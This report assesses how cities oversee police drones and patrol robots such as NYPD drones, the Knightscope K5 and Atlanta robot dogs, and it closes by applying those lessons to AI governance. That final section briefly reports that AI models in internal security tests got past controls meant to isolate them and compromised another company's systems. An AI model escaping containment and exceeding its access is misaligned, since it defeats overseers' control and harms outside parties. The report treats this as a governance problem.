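Mayor Eric Adams announced the start of the first responder programme on 13 November 2024, when officials put the past year's flights at more than 4,000. Police had told Congress about their plans in May, and by the end of September they had already flown 1,715 first responder missions, about three times their total drone flights in 2023. The 2023 total appears to leave out 24 training and test flights.

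The second row of the table may matter more for oversight. The police policy listed specific uses, such as searches and hostage situations, and added a general category for anything else the chief approved. The chief did not need any outside body to agree. Police used this category five times in 2022, but a year later it covered about 70% of their flights, so the exception had become the main use of the drones.

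Before the Labor Day weekend of 2023, a police official said the department would use drones to respond to complaints about large gatherings, including private parties. The department's addendum updating the approved uses of drones is dated 8 September, four days after the holiday. It is unclear whether these flights prompted the addendum.

Some of the other uses are easier to defend. The transit police fly drones after school to look for children riding on the roofs of trains. When they find one, they have the train stopped and show the footage to the child's parents.

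The audit, published on 18 December 2024, found that the police policy gave an incomplete and partly false picture of the drones. The policy left out their ability to fly fully autonomously or on preset routes, make two- and three-dimensional maps, and carry two-way audio. It also left out an attachment for breaking windows to get into buildings.

The policy was also wrong about supervision. It stated that a technical unit called TARU operated and supervised every flight, but units including the transit, emergency and counterterrorism branches had run drones without TARU. A reorganisation in August 2024 combined several of these programmes in a new Drone Team. The chain of command determines who is responsible for a bad flight, but the team's commander did not report directly to the chief of department as the policy required.

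The auditors could not establish whether police had followed their own rules. In May 2024, the auditors had asked for deployment records from all units. Police sent some on 13 December, five days before publication, but these covered only the transit programme.

In March 2025 the NYPD (2025) accepted all ten of the auditors' recommendations, a marked change from its response to their first audit under the POST Act. The February 2026 policy carries out much of what the department promised. It names each model of drone, lists the window-breaker and the mapping functions, and describes the risks of crashes and battery fires. Police also record that they deleted an earlier statement that the drones used no artificial intelligence, after members of the public pointed out that the term had no standard definition. Deleting it was wise, since the policy now describes software that recognises and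 follows people.

The section on supervision is less convincing. It still has TARU's commanders decide on non-emergency flights, and it doesn't mention the Drone Team that the auditors described. The department may have reorganised again, but if it hasn't, the policy repeats one of the errors it was supposed to correct.

The promise on facial recognition also has a gap. The drones cannot recognise faces, but according to a footnote, police may take a still from the video and run it through their separate facial recognition system. They can do this long after the flight because the department keeps the footage for 39 months. It keeps no video from its ground robots, so an auditor has far more to examine after a drone flight over a street than after Digidog walks through a flat.

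### How a free trial affects oversight

A free trial, like a gift, removes the objection to the price, but a city can still require a vote. Minneapolis's council had to approve the contract even though it cost nothing, and the ACLU's model ordinance requires approval before police borrow a device. Free trials are more dangerous in a city where elected officials review a proposal only if it involves spending. Police there could fly drones for months before anyone voted on the cost, and would gain the same momentum that San Francisco's police get from the year of use Proposition E allows.

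A trial can create some of this momentum even when officials do vote, as Los Angeles shows. Los Angeles police began a drone trial in June 2025. By the time the police commission considered the $2.1 million expansion, the department had trained nine officers and two supervisors to operate the drones.

Whiting wrote that there was "no such thing as a free lunch" and that Skydio clearly expected the results to persuade the city to pay. He still voted for the trial because a paid programme would have needed another council vote and probably competitive bids. His colleague Aurin Chowdhury answered that "nothing is free" and that the trial would damage residents' trust.

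Whiting's safeguard is real, but his own reasoning weakens it. He wanted a "large overhaul" of the city's rules and oversight before it committed to a paid programme. The trial could have begun on 20 July, four days after the vote and long before the city could have completed such an overhaul. The borrowed drones' cameras would have been as intrusive as those in a paid programme, and for 75 days people in north Minneapolis would have lived under them with rules that Whiting, who supported the trial, thought inadequate for a permanent programme.

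Todd Barnette, the city's safety commissioner, said after the vote that Minneapolis had lost a chance to judge drones on local evidence instead of assumptions. He had a point, because St. Paul's numbers can't show how drones would work in another city. But counting flights and arrests for 75 days would not have shown whether drones help, a gap that St. Paul's numbers also have. To find out, the city would need to compare similar calls with and without drones, and record how often officers turned back, how often drones filmed people unconnected to the call, and how many residents complained.

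The council could also have decided before the first flight what results would count as failure, and had someone other than Skydio or the police measure them. It could have required the company to remove the docks on the last day unless members voted to keep them, so that the programme would end if the council did nothing.

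## Patrol robots in public and private places

A landlord usually doesn't need a council's permission to have a robot patrol his car park, whereas Minneapolis's council could turn down Skydio's drones because the city's own police wanted to fly them. Shopping centres had used the Knightscope K5 patrol robot for several years before New York's police tried one in a subway station in 2023. Apartment complexes near Atlanta now share live video from their robots with the police.

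### What the K5 does without a driver

The K5 patrols a set route at up to three miles an hour. It has six lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and 13 sonar sensors to detect obstacles, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), a trade magazine. It can use ramps but not stairs. It runs for two and a half to three hours, then recharges itself in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Knightscope's product sheet.

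The robot films in every direction and has a thermal camera and microphones. Software picks out people, licence plates and nearby electronic devices. In 2017 each camera could read up to 300 plates a minute, and customers could get an alert when someone on a "blacklist" was in the area, according to the San Francisco Business Times article *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017).

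The customer's staff follow all this in a web browser. They can watch live video, download recordings, receive alerts about people in restricted areas and talk to those people through the robot, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot*. Passers-by can press a button on the robot to call for help.

People still decide where the robot patrols, whether an alert matters and whether to call the police. But the robot's software influences which events the staff notice, and a false match can endanger someone the robot never touches, as a plate reader's mistake endangered Brian Hofer.

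The robot has also struggled with routine work. San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024 and then declined a one-year, $21,000 lease. A spokesperson said in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that the robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded.

### The subway trial in New York

Mayor Eric Adams announced the K5 in April 2023, the same day as the return of Digidog. Police planned a seven-month pilot, according to Fortune (2023), but when the robot reached the Times Square station on 22 September, Adams described a two-month trial. The robot would work from midnight to 6 a.m. in the main station area, away from the platforms, and spend the first two weeks mapping the station. Adams promised that it would record video but not sound, and would not use facial recognition.

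In the City of New York's *Transcript Mayor Adams makes public safety related announcement*, Adams boasted that the city was leasing the robot for $9 an hour, "below minimum wage", and paid only while it was operating. A reporter pointed out that the officers assigned to walk with the robot cost much more than that. Adams replied that they would be there only during the trial, to answer questions from the public, and that afterwards the robot would patrol alone.

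Sommerfeldt reports in *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that two officers had to accompany the K5 at all times, partly to prevent vandalism. The city therefore never tested the cheap, unaccompanied patrol that Adams had advertised. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* quotes a security guard at the station who complained that the police would "never let it do anything" and said he rarely saw it away from its charger.

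The trial's cost is also unclear. Officials had estimated about $12,250 for seven months, or close to $9 an hour for six hours a night. But patrols stopped in early December, and a spokesman for Adams confirmed that the city was paying for a six-month contract while the robot sat in storage. He would not disclose the total. If the city paid the full $12,250 for about 60 nights of patrols, each hour cost about $34, not including the officers' wages.

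### What the auditors found missing

In its May 2024 audit, the New York City Department of Investigation agreed that addenda to existing camera policies were enough to cover the K5 but found several problems with what police had written about the robot.

The most serious problem concerned safety. New York police wrote that the K5 had no known health or safety issues, although a K5 had run over and injured a 16-month-old child at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company called this a "freakish accident" and said the boy had run backwards into the machine as it veered to avoid him. In 2017 another K5 failed to detect steps at a retail complex in Washington, D.C., and drove into a fountain. Police could have found both accidents with a quick news search. The auditors could not confirm that New York's robot was the same version, but they still thought a machine of about 400 pounds,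 moving by itself through a crowded station, needed more research and an account of the risks.

The policy also contradicted Mayor Adams's promise that the K5 would not record sound. It stated that the robot kept video and acoustic data for 30 days, and the auditors called this accurate. Either the robot did record sound, or police had described a function they had switched off, and a passenger who had heard the promise would not have known which.

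Police also made an error about biometric measurement. In April they said the K5 used none, but they corrected this in December, around the time patrols ended, because its thermal sensors can alert staff to dangerously high temperatures. Police had put the K5 under the cameras policy, which was meant for cameras that officers use to look into dangerous rooms. The policy also required officers to request each use and get a supervisor's approval. The chief of transit instead approved a fixed route once, and the K5 patrolled it every night, which makes sense for a patrol robot.

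The auditors couldn't check whether police had followed those rules. The only record they received about the trial was a deployment plan dated two weeks after the launch, and they got nothing when they asked about the results.

Adams had promised to assess the robot's effectiveness after two months, but the city does not appear to have published an assessment. In February 2024, when reporters found the K5 behind glass in an empty shop in the station, Adams's spokesman said the city was still considering other places for it. A Knightscope executive disputed that the robot had been retired for good. The trial ended that month, and police later told the auditors they had no plans to use the robot again.

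No official gave a reason. Shane Ferro of the Legal Aid Society called the robot a "gimmick" and said police had never explained what it could do that the station's cameras couldn't. Her criticism was reasonable because the station already had an extensive camera network, though the robot also had a help button, which the cameras lacked. The need for two officers probably also counted against the robot, because Adams had justified it partly by citing a staff shortage.

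NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) lists the K5 addenda in its history but now covers only pole-mounted and handheld cameras. If police leased another K5, the 2025 amendment would probably require a separate policy for it.

### The animal shelter in San Francisco

In early November 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, a non-profit animal shelter, began using a K5 in its car park and on the pavements around its block in the Mission District. Jennifer Scarlett, its president, blamed nearby homeless encampments for needles, car break-ins and other crime. The robot cost about $6 an hour to rent, when the city's minimum wage was $14. Scarlett said paying people to patrol around the clock would be too expensive.

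After the patrols began, the tents around the shelter disappeared and there were fewer break-ins. Scarlett acknowledged that the robot might not have been the cause. About a week after it arrived, a group setting up camp threw a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism* reported that one tent remained across the street, where the robot did not go. If the robot did move people, they may have gone only as far as the next block.

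Fran Taylor, who lived nearby, came across the K5 while walking her dog. The dog lunged and barked, and Taylor shouted at the robot, which stopped about ten feet away. She wrote to the shelter and copied the mayor and the supervisors. She worried that robots would bump into pedestrians, and she saw this one's route and cameras as "an obvious attack" on people already struggling to survive in an expensive city.

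On 1 December the city's public works department told the shelter that the robot was on public pavements without proper approval. The shelter faced a penalty of up to $1,000 a day unless it got a permit or kept the robot off them. It took the robot off the pavements, and by the middle of the month it had given up the K5, after widely shared news reports brought the shelter hundreds of messages "inciting violence and vandalism" (quoted in Morris, 2017, *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*).

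The city had acted within weeks, but its pavement permit requirement addressed only the narrower of Taylor's two complaints, about who may occupy public space. The shelter had a reasonable case on that point, since Scarlett said the robot was easier to walk around than an encampment. The requirement did not address whether a charity should use a camera robot to discourage homeless people from sleeping nearby, and it did not apply in the shelter's own car park. The robot left the car park because of public anger.

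San Francisco was finishing a law on pavement robots that same month, but it covered only delivery robots. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) requires companies testing these robots to keep a human operator within 30 feet, carry insurance, explain how they will protect video and other data, and report collisions and complaints every month. Similar conditions would have suited security robots, whose main function is to collect video.

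### Robot dogs and the police near Atlanta

Several apartment complexes around Atlanta use robots from a local company, Undaunted Robotic Security. The robots are remotely operated, though local reporters sometimes call them autonomous. The company's staff watch a property's fixed cameras, and when they see something suspicious, they release a robot from its dock and drive it to the scene. Bryan Dinner, who founded the company, advertises human control as an advantage over AI.

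In July 2026 the police in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, announced that they could connect to such robots. The apartment complexes own them, but authorised staff at the department's Real Time Crime Center can receive live video and sound during "qualifying" calls, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). Dinner said police could "see, hear, and speak through the robots", as quoted in 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026). Police said the partnership helped them identify and arrest a murder suspect.

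In May, an Undaunted operator watched someone trying to break into cars at a complex in Atlanta, called the police and sent out robots. Officers who arrived spoke with the operator to confirm the identity of the suspect, who was 15, WSB-TV reported.

Dinner says many of his customers are affordable housing complexes that cannot pay for enough guards. Some tenants may well prefer a robot to nothing, but they also live with its cameras every day. It is unclear whether tenants in DeKalb County had any say in sharing the video, which calls qualify, or whether the county's elected commissioners voted on the arrangement. The police say they do not monitor the robots continuously and that departmental policy and audits govern access, though the department can change that policy itself.

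### Why surveillance ordinances miss private robots

Surveillance ordinances bind only city departments, so a landlord can buy a robot without an impact report or a hearing. The Fourth Amendment also restricts the government, so private owners are generally free to film their property and give the video to police. An owner who bought a robot to catch burglars will usually want to help, but if an owner refuses, police can seek a warrant or subpoena.

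Live police access to a private robot is a harder case. The POST Act applies to surveillance technology "operated by or at the direction of" New York's police, which would normally exclude a landlord's robot. If officers told the operator where to send the robot, or spoke to a tenant through it, they would have a much weaker argument that the Act didn't cover it. If they only watched the video, it would be less clear whether the Act applied.

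A city can close much of this gap without regulating landlords by treating the police's connection to a private robot as itself a surveillance technology. Oakland's plan to connect private cameras to Flock, for example, went through the privacy commission and a public council vote. A city could also require police to log every connection and publish the totals. These measures would not stop an owner from emailing a recording to a detective, but banning that would make it harder for crime victims to get help.

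### Rules that apply to the owner

Pavement permits, which cities control, are the quickest way for them to regulate patrol robots, as San Francisco found. At an Atlanta loft building, one robot dog patrols inside the gate and another patrols along the outside. A permit requirement could cover the second robot if it uses a public pavement. Permits don't apply in courtyards, lobbies or private car parks, where most of these robots work.

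Most states license security guards or the firms that employ them, typically after a background check and some training. These rules are designed for guards who work on site. At one Atlanta apartment complex, the operator of a robot dog named Beth works in Bogotá, Colombia, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*. That operator does part of a guard's job, but it is unclear whether Georgia would require a licence, and the state would have trouble enforcing that requirement abroad. A state legislature, though usually not a city, could require firms to use licensed operators for any security robot in the state, wherever the operators are.

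State privacy laws cover some of the data. SB 34, the California law at issue in Oakland's second lawsuit, also applies to private plate readers. Their owners must publish a policy on how they use the data, and people harmed by a violation can sue. But the law's ban on sharing data with federal and out-of-state agencies applies only to public bodies. California's consumer privacy law gives people rights over the data larger businesses hold about them, but it exempts non-profits such as the San Francisco shelter. California also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, though a court might not consider a chat beside a robot in a car park confidential.

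A person injured by a robot can sue its owner or manufacturer for negligence. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to prevent accidents like the one in 2016, and compulsory insurance would make victims more likely to be paid. Liability does much less to limit surveillance. A man who moves his tent because a robot keeps filming him has no physical injury to prove in court and probably has no lawyer.

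So far, customers have removed more of these robots than regulators have. Proof News, in an investigation published with 404 Media, found at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Dublin, Ohio, dropped a K5 from a downtown park in May 2026, less than ten months into a two-year trial, because the robot had not identified any crimes or led to any tickets or arrests. In Salem, Oregon, three robots recorded license plates in a parking garage and shared data with police. The city ended the three-month trial because it had no more money for the robots.

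Owners cancel contracts for robots that disappoint them, but this doesn't protect the public from robots that owners find useful. The robots in DeKalb County, for example, helped lead to a murder arrest, so the landlords and the police both have a reason to keep them.

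## Which controls changed what the police did

A landlord can get rid of a patrol robot by letting its lease run out. Cities have had more trouble controlling police robots, because the department that wants a robot usually also drafts its rules, logs its uses and answers questions about it. Many of the controls that cities tried improved the written policy, but fewer changed what officers did with the robots, and even fewer changed it for long.

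### Four tests

1. Did the control act before deployment? Refusing a request is easier than taking a robot away from officers who already use it.
2. Did it bind the department? Police may lawfully decline an auditor's advice, but they may not ignore a council's refusal under AB 481.
3. Did it change actual use? A new sentence in a policy passes this test only if officers then used a machine differently, stopped using it or never got it.
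4. Did the change last? Two years is a reasonable minimum, because by then public attention has usually moved on and the mayor may have too.

The table shows the results of these tests for a clear case of each control. Proposition E loosened control, but the table includes it because voters could have used the same power to tighten control.

| Control | Case | Before deployment? | Bound the police? | Changed use? | Lasted two years? |
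|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval vote | San Francisco, ban on deadly robots, 2022 | Yes, before police armed one | Yes | Unknown, since police had no plan to arm one | Yes |
| Approval vote | Minneapolis, drone trial, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the trial did not happen | Too early |
| Disclosure rule | New York, POST Act, 2020 | No, robots came before their own policy | Only to publish | No clear sign | Separate robot policy dates from 2026 |
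| Commission | Oakland, armed robots, 2022 | Yes | Only once the ban was in a police order | Unknown, since police had never loaded a live round | Apparently |
| Inspector general | New York, audits of 2022 and 2024 | No | No | No clear sign, though policies improved | Too early, as most changes came in 2026 |
| Public protest | New York, first robot dog, 2021 | No | No | Yes, police returned it | No |
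| Budget | Wichita, one robot dog instead of two, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the SWAT team got none | Too early |
| Lawsuit | Oakland, licence plate readers, 2021–24 | No | Yes, through a settlement | Partly | In dispute in a second lawsuit |
| Ballot measure | San Francisco, Proposition E, 2024 | Removed most advance approval | Mainly bound the supervisors | Yes, police could try technology sooner | Yes |

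No control clearly passes all four tests. Votes on approval and funding come closest, because a council can hold them before police have the machine and the police must obey the result. But the refusals in Minneapolis and Wichita are only months old. San Francisco's ban has lasted, but there is no known case in which it stopped police from killing someone with a robot.

Protest got the quickest result, but also the least lasting. New York's police gave up their robot dog within weeks of the worst publicity, and the next mayor brought it back two years later. The inspector general's audits had a slower but more lasting effect, because police acted on much of the auditors' advice only after the council made it law.

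That history also makes it hard to assess the controls separately. San Francisco's supervisors used the same law to approve deadly robots and, a week later, after the protests, to ban them.

### What researchers have counted across cities

Studies that compare cities have mostly counted documents, because cities publish those but seldom publish much about what officers do. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, looked for evidence that the first 14 places with local surveillance laws were carrying them out. She found active oversight in seven and none in four. Two laws were too new to judge, and she could not verify Nashville's from public documents. The four places without active oversight tended to be smaller, so their police may have had nothing to submit.

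Fidler set a low standard for counting a place as active, since three of the seven that met it had so far only produced reports. She ranked Oakland among the three with the most complete implementation, because the city had approved technologies or policies, required revisions and finished its annual reporting. Five months later, Oakland's police admitted they had missed three years of the licence plate reader audits promised in their policy. A city could therefore do well on Fidler's measure even if its police didn't follow their own policy.

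Rebecca Williams compared 16 of these laws in the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* (2021). Fifteen required an annual report, but she could find reports for 2020 from only five places. She looked in April 2021, so some reports may have been late rather than missing. Some reports contained little. The Bay Area's transit agency called a tool cost-effective without comparing it with anything else, and Seattle relied on a lack of complaints to judge whether a technology affected some groups unfairly.

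Williams also found that 14 of the laws made exceptions for such things as emergencies, technical patches and large events, and only four provided for independent review. Some laws let a city discipline staff or cancel a contract, but she found no readily available evidence of how often any city had done so.

Two other reviews from around that time say less about police conduct. The Samuelson Clinic at Berkeley's law school published one in 2021 that mainly compares what the laws require. EFF recommends it to people drafting new ordinances. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported significant improvements in transparency and accountability, but only in "successful jurisdictions", which makes the finding nearly circular. The firm thought many of the laws were too recent to judge and considered New York's the weakest.

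Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, focused on Seattle's ordinance and surveyed efforts in five other cities to see whether surveillance laws could also help people find unfair algorithms. They thought some of the procedures could help, especially detailed descriptions of each technology and limits on its use. But Seattle's staff had overlooked the machine learning in their tools, so reviewers could follow every step and still miss how the software reached its results. They recommended adding a risk assessment to each review and making clearer legal distinctions between types of system.

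Katell and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, then designed a toolkit to help outsiders spot what the staff had missed. It had a flowchart for identifying algorithmic systems, a list of questions to ask about them and a demonstration of facial recognition. The team had planned it for government employees, but a civil rights organisation encouraged them to design it for community organisers.

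### How often councils refuse

*Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) has the most useful count of refusals. The paper, which includes an analysis by Brian Hofer's organisation, Secure Justice, was written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt a surveillance ordinance and a privacy commission. By 6 January 2022, the seven Californian jurisdictions with such ordinances had permanently rejected one proposal in total, and none had ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had.

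The paper doesn't give the total number of proposals, but Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about ten policies each. Roughly estimated, about one proposal in 190 was permanently rejected.

This suited the paper's purpose because it suggested that an approval rule need not obstruct the police. In the paper, Darren Pytel, the police chief in Davis, said that his council had approved "most of what we've asked for" and that the real goal had been disclosure. Opponents of police surveillance can read the same figure as evidence that approval is a formality. Williams reports that one group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, wants to end the campaign for these ordinances. Such critics think that formal review entrenches technologies that cities should ban.

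A low rejection rate fits either view, because councils and commissions often sent proposals back or had them amended, and a department that expects a rejection may never submit a proposal. The effect of an approval rule would then show up in the wording of policies and in requests that police never made, which nobody has counted.

The paper is less convincing on whether staff obeyed the policies. It notes that no jurisdiction had disciplined anyone after a complaint, and treats this as a sign of compliance. But by then Oakland's police had admitted to the missing audits, so it is at least as likely that cities seldom punish even the violations they know about.

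No comparable count appears to exist for the years since 2022. Refusals are easier to find in 2026, but not all of them came through surveillance ordinances. Minneapolis's council turned down a contract, and St. Paul's withdrew a grant application. San Diego's council did use its ordinance to withdraw approval for plate readers already in service, which went further than any of the seven jurisdictions had gone by 2022.

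### Compliance with California's equipment law

AB 481 provides a broader test than the ordinances because it covers every police agency in California, including those in places where local politicians never wanted such a law. Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments in February and March 2026. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. That is 23 agencies out of 108. (A footnote names nine sheriffs, but another footnote lists two of them, Kern and Monterey, as missing the 2022 report.)

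Twelve agencies had posted no annual report. Others, including the police in Orange and Santa Rosa, posted reports at first and then stopped. The vast majority of agencies left out something the law requires, such as the cost of staff time.

Lindsay-Poland and Tu both work for AFSC, which campaigns against this equipment, and Tu was the one who asked Oakland's police about live ammunition. But their method is simple, and anyone who doubts a finding can look at the same websites.

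A full set of documents doesn't prove much either. The Los Angeles police are among the 16 departments, yet the Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that they did not effectively track equipment such as grenades and tear gas, or give details of when, why and how they used it. Carlsbad's police are also on the list, although Lindsay-Poland and Tu complain elsewhere that the department's "annual report" is only an inventory. A department can also get onto the list by posting old reports late. Santa Ana's police are on it, although LAist reported that a commander told residents at a community meeting that the department had been out of compliance for two years.

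The statute also doesn't define "use", so the published figures are hard to compare. Los Angeles police don't report displaying equipment in public, which they call deployment, while Long Beach police count deployments and uses separately, according to the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025). About half of the state's sheriffs leave some or all of their assault rifles out of their reports. The two organisations also say some elected bodies "rubber stamped" policies and reports without comment.

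This means residents in much of California can't track from year to year which robots their police have and how often they use them, although the law was supposed to let them. None of this shows that police misused a robot.

### Do agencies record only what they can ignore?

Pandey and Saxena argue that public consultation often changes little because an agency can account only for input it has written down, and it chooses the categories for recording that input before anyone speaks. Attendance figures and lists of concerns fit these categories easily, but a demand that the agency not use the system at all doesn't, and neither does testimony that the agency itself is doing harm. The agency leaves such objections out of the record or records them as one preference among several. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states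 simplify society to administer it. They think it happens even when officials act in good faith.

The evidence comes from 22 documents about three cases, none involving a robot. Eight concern software that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. Seven concern Project Green Light, a camera programme in Detroit to which police added facial recognition, and seven concern Oakland's surveillance rules. The documents include contracts, ordinances, official evaluations, minutes and a few from outside government.

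Pandey and Saxena coded each document for five things: whether residents speak in it or appear only as a statistic, what words describe residents' input, how officials justify the decision, where in the text residents appear, and which residents' claims the document omits. They counted an omission only if another document in the collection contained the missing claim. Both coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion. Because they chose the cases for their differences, the results can't show how common the pattern is.

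Allegheny County, which uses software to score families, states in a list of frequently asked questions that it sought public input through various meetings, including six about the project, but it doesn't say what objections people raised. According to a separate evaluation, the "external stakeholders" included caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents list the families as participants. Police reports on robots contain similar entries. San Diego's police recorded three people and no questions at their meetings on the armoured loader. This satisfied the procedure, but the council learned almost nothing about what residents thought.

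The Detroit example is weaker. At a 2020 council meeting, the activist Tawana Petty said police were using facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member explained his vote by saying crime victims wanted police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the official record turned Petty's charge of racism into a preference that the council could outweigh. But the document they analyse is a local radio station's report of the meeting, and a journalist's choice of quotations is poor evidence of how a city records objections.

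Oakland is their exception, a "partial escape" from the trap. They attribute it to four conditions: the power to refuse was in the law before any proposal came up, a body outside the police reviewed each one, the department had to justify its request, and it had to report every year. They credit all four to residents who organised politically and built up legal authority outside the police.

They describe the outside body as legally independent, which overstates the independence of a commission that could only advise and that relied on the city for staff and legal help. They also go too far in claiming that demands for non-deployment are missing from every official record. The Oakland commission explicitly asked the council to suspend the plate readers, and the council chose a milder measure. Better records would not have helped, because the commission's supporters did not have the votes.

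Residents have also changed decisions through the kind of formal procedure Pandey and Saxena distrust. Besides the robot bans in San Francisco and Oakland, the American Friends Service Committee's *Stopping killer police robots and militarization* describes several successes under AB 481.

- Alameda County: the sheriff wanted more pepper-ball launchers for a jail that already had 114. After residents kept coming to meetings to object, a county supervisor who had been one of his strongest supporters said he would vote against any policy that included them.
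- Santa Cruz: police left 70 rifles off their inventory because they considered them standard issue. Residents pointed out that officers on bicycles and at the beach didn't carry them, and the council told police to add them.
- Richmond: police heavily revised their policy, which now forbids using flashbangs on a person in a mental health crisis.

AFSC worked on these campaigns and chose which ones to publicise, so the campaigns show that residents can win but not how often. Some victories may not last. AFSC sued the city of Orange for records of its equipment and got all of them within weeks, but Orange is one of the places where police later stopped posting annual reports.

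Most of these successes are consistent with a milder version of the argument. Residents usually won when they asked for something an official could write into a policy, such as a ban on a particular use or an entry missing from an inventory. Police in San Francisco and Oakland kept their robots, and those in Santa Cruz kept their rifles. Minneapolis is harder to reconcile with this version because the council refused the drones outright, as opponents wanted, although one member's objection to the supplier may have decided the vote.

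Pandey and Saxena say a single well-designed consultation would prove them wrong if it gave residents real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. None of the robot disputes qualifies. California's residents had a state law to rely on, Minneapolis's council had to approve the contract, and New Yorkers got rid of the first robot dog through bad publicity, without any consultation. The test is so narrow that residents could get what they wanted in many cases without disproving the theory.

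They also argue that an agency does separate harm when it keeps asking people to testify and never answers them. Their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. San Francisco's meetings on police equipment drew no feedback in 2026, which could be a sign of the same fatigue. But people may also have stayed away because they had already won the ban they wanted.

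### Other explanations for the same results

Cities with strict rules may have been wary of their police to begin with, so effects attributed to the rules may come from those earlier attitudes. *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (Fidler and Liu, 2020) provides some support for this. It covers five cities where proposed ordinances had stalled. Police had opposed the proposal from the start in four, and mayors with veto powers had objected in three. In Miami Beach, the proposal never returned to the council's agenda after police sent a memo against it. Surveillance ordinances therefore probably pass more often where police are willing to accept them or too weak to stop them. The paper did not check this against the 14 places that had passed ordinances.

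AB 481 makes it easier to separate the effect of the law from that of local attitudes, because it applied to every Californian city at once. San Francisco and Oakland used it to restrict force by robots, but Tu thought most other departments' policies did not rule such force out. Since the law was the same everywhere, local politics must account for much of the difference. But San Francisco's politics had not led to a rule before the law put the question of deadly force on the agenda.

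Publicity may have done more than any law to change what the police did. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* lists police projects that ran into trouble in cities that did not yet have a surveillance ordinance. Seattle's mayor cancelled a drone programme after residents learned of it and objected. San Jose police apologised for secretly applying for federal money and acquiring a drone. San Francisco's reversal after a week of protests also suggests that publicity mattered.

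People on the same side disagree about why the Oakland police changed course. AFSC says it was because of press reports, while Tu, who works at AFSC, suspected it was because of the approaching legal deadline. Both could be true, since a deadline gives police a reason to settle and news coverage makes it embarrassing to hold out.

Publicity seems to have lasting effects only when it leads to a binding rule. San Francisco's supervisors wrote their change of mind into an ordinance, while New York's police made no binding promise when they returned their robot dog.

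Police use ground robots so rarely that it is still impossible to tell whether any of these controls made people safer. San Francisco's police used throwable robots seven times in 2025 and reported no injuries. Even if each use had a one-in-three chance of injuring someone, there would be about a 6% chance of seven uses without an injury (two-thirds to the seventh power), so this record rules out only very high injury rates.

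The police's own argument has the same problem. Los Angeles's robot dog may have kept an officer from being shot in one of its seven reported uses, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. Bans on deadly force are even harder to assess, because police in cities without a ban do not appear to have killed anyone with a robot since Dallas police did.

Drones could provide better evidence. New York's police flew them thousands of times in 2024, enough to compare flights before and after a change in the rules. But researchers would need the flight records, which even the city's auditors could not get in full.

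## How far the lessons carry over to AI systems

Police departments are not alone in starting to use a machine, adding to what it can do and then reporting on it themselves. Government agencies do this with software that scores or identifies people, and so do the companies that build the most capable AI models. The cities' experience with robots might therefore help anyone who wants outside control over AI. The argument runs roughly like this:

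1. Organisations buy or build both police robots and AI systems before the public hears of them.
2. Both gain abilities after someone has approved them.
3. Outsiders judge both mainly on the operator's account.
4. Some local controls reduced these problems with robots.
5. So similar controls would probably reduce them with AI.

The fourth claim is doubtful because none of the cities' controls clearly passed all four tests of timing, legal force, effect and durability. Even if AI systems were just like police robots, the cities' experience would suggest only modest success in controlling them. How well the first three claims apply depends on the kind of AI. Software that a city agency uses to make decisions about people is much more like a police robot than ChatGPT is, and a driverless taxi is in between.

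### Secrecy before use

Residents learned about robots late mainly where no rule required police to announce them early. New York's police took Digidog into homes before any final policy mentioned it, but Los Angeles debated a robot dog for months before accepting it, and Minneapolis rejected Skydio's drones before their first flight. This is mildly encouraging for AI because it suggests that better rules can prevent such secrecy.

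Government software has a similar history. According to Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, some agencies adopted algorithms without the public notice and comment period that normally precedes a new regulation, and errors and harms followed. Agencies also have fewer occasions to announce new software than new robots, because a robot is a separate purchase, while a prediction tool may come as a new feature in a program the agency has licensed for years.

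Driverless taxi companies are less secretive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, needs a state permit to run its taxis in California. Its cars drove themselves on freeways for years before it began selling freeway rides in California in November 2025.

The claim about secrecy is strongest for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a stage of "internal deployment" before any release, so the company's staff can be working with a model that the public knows nothing about. Harm can also come before release. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal security tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered those tests.

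### New abilities after approval

Someone usually had to buy or attach something to give a police robot a new ability. The laser scanner on New York's robot dog appears in the purchase records, and in Dallas an officer had to put the explosive on the robot's arm.

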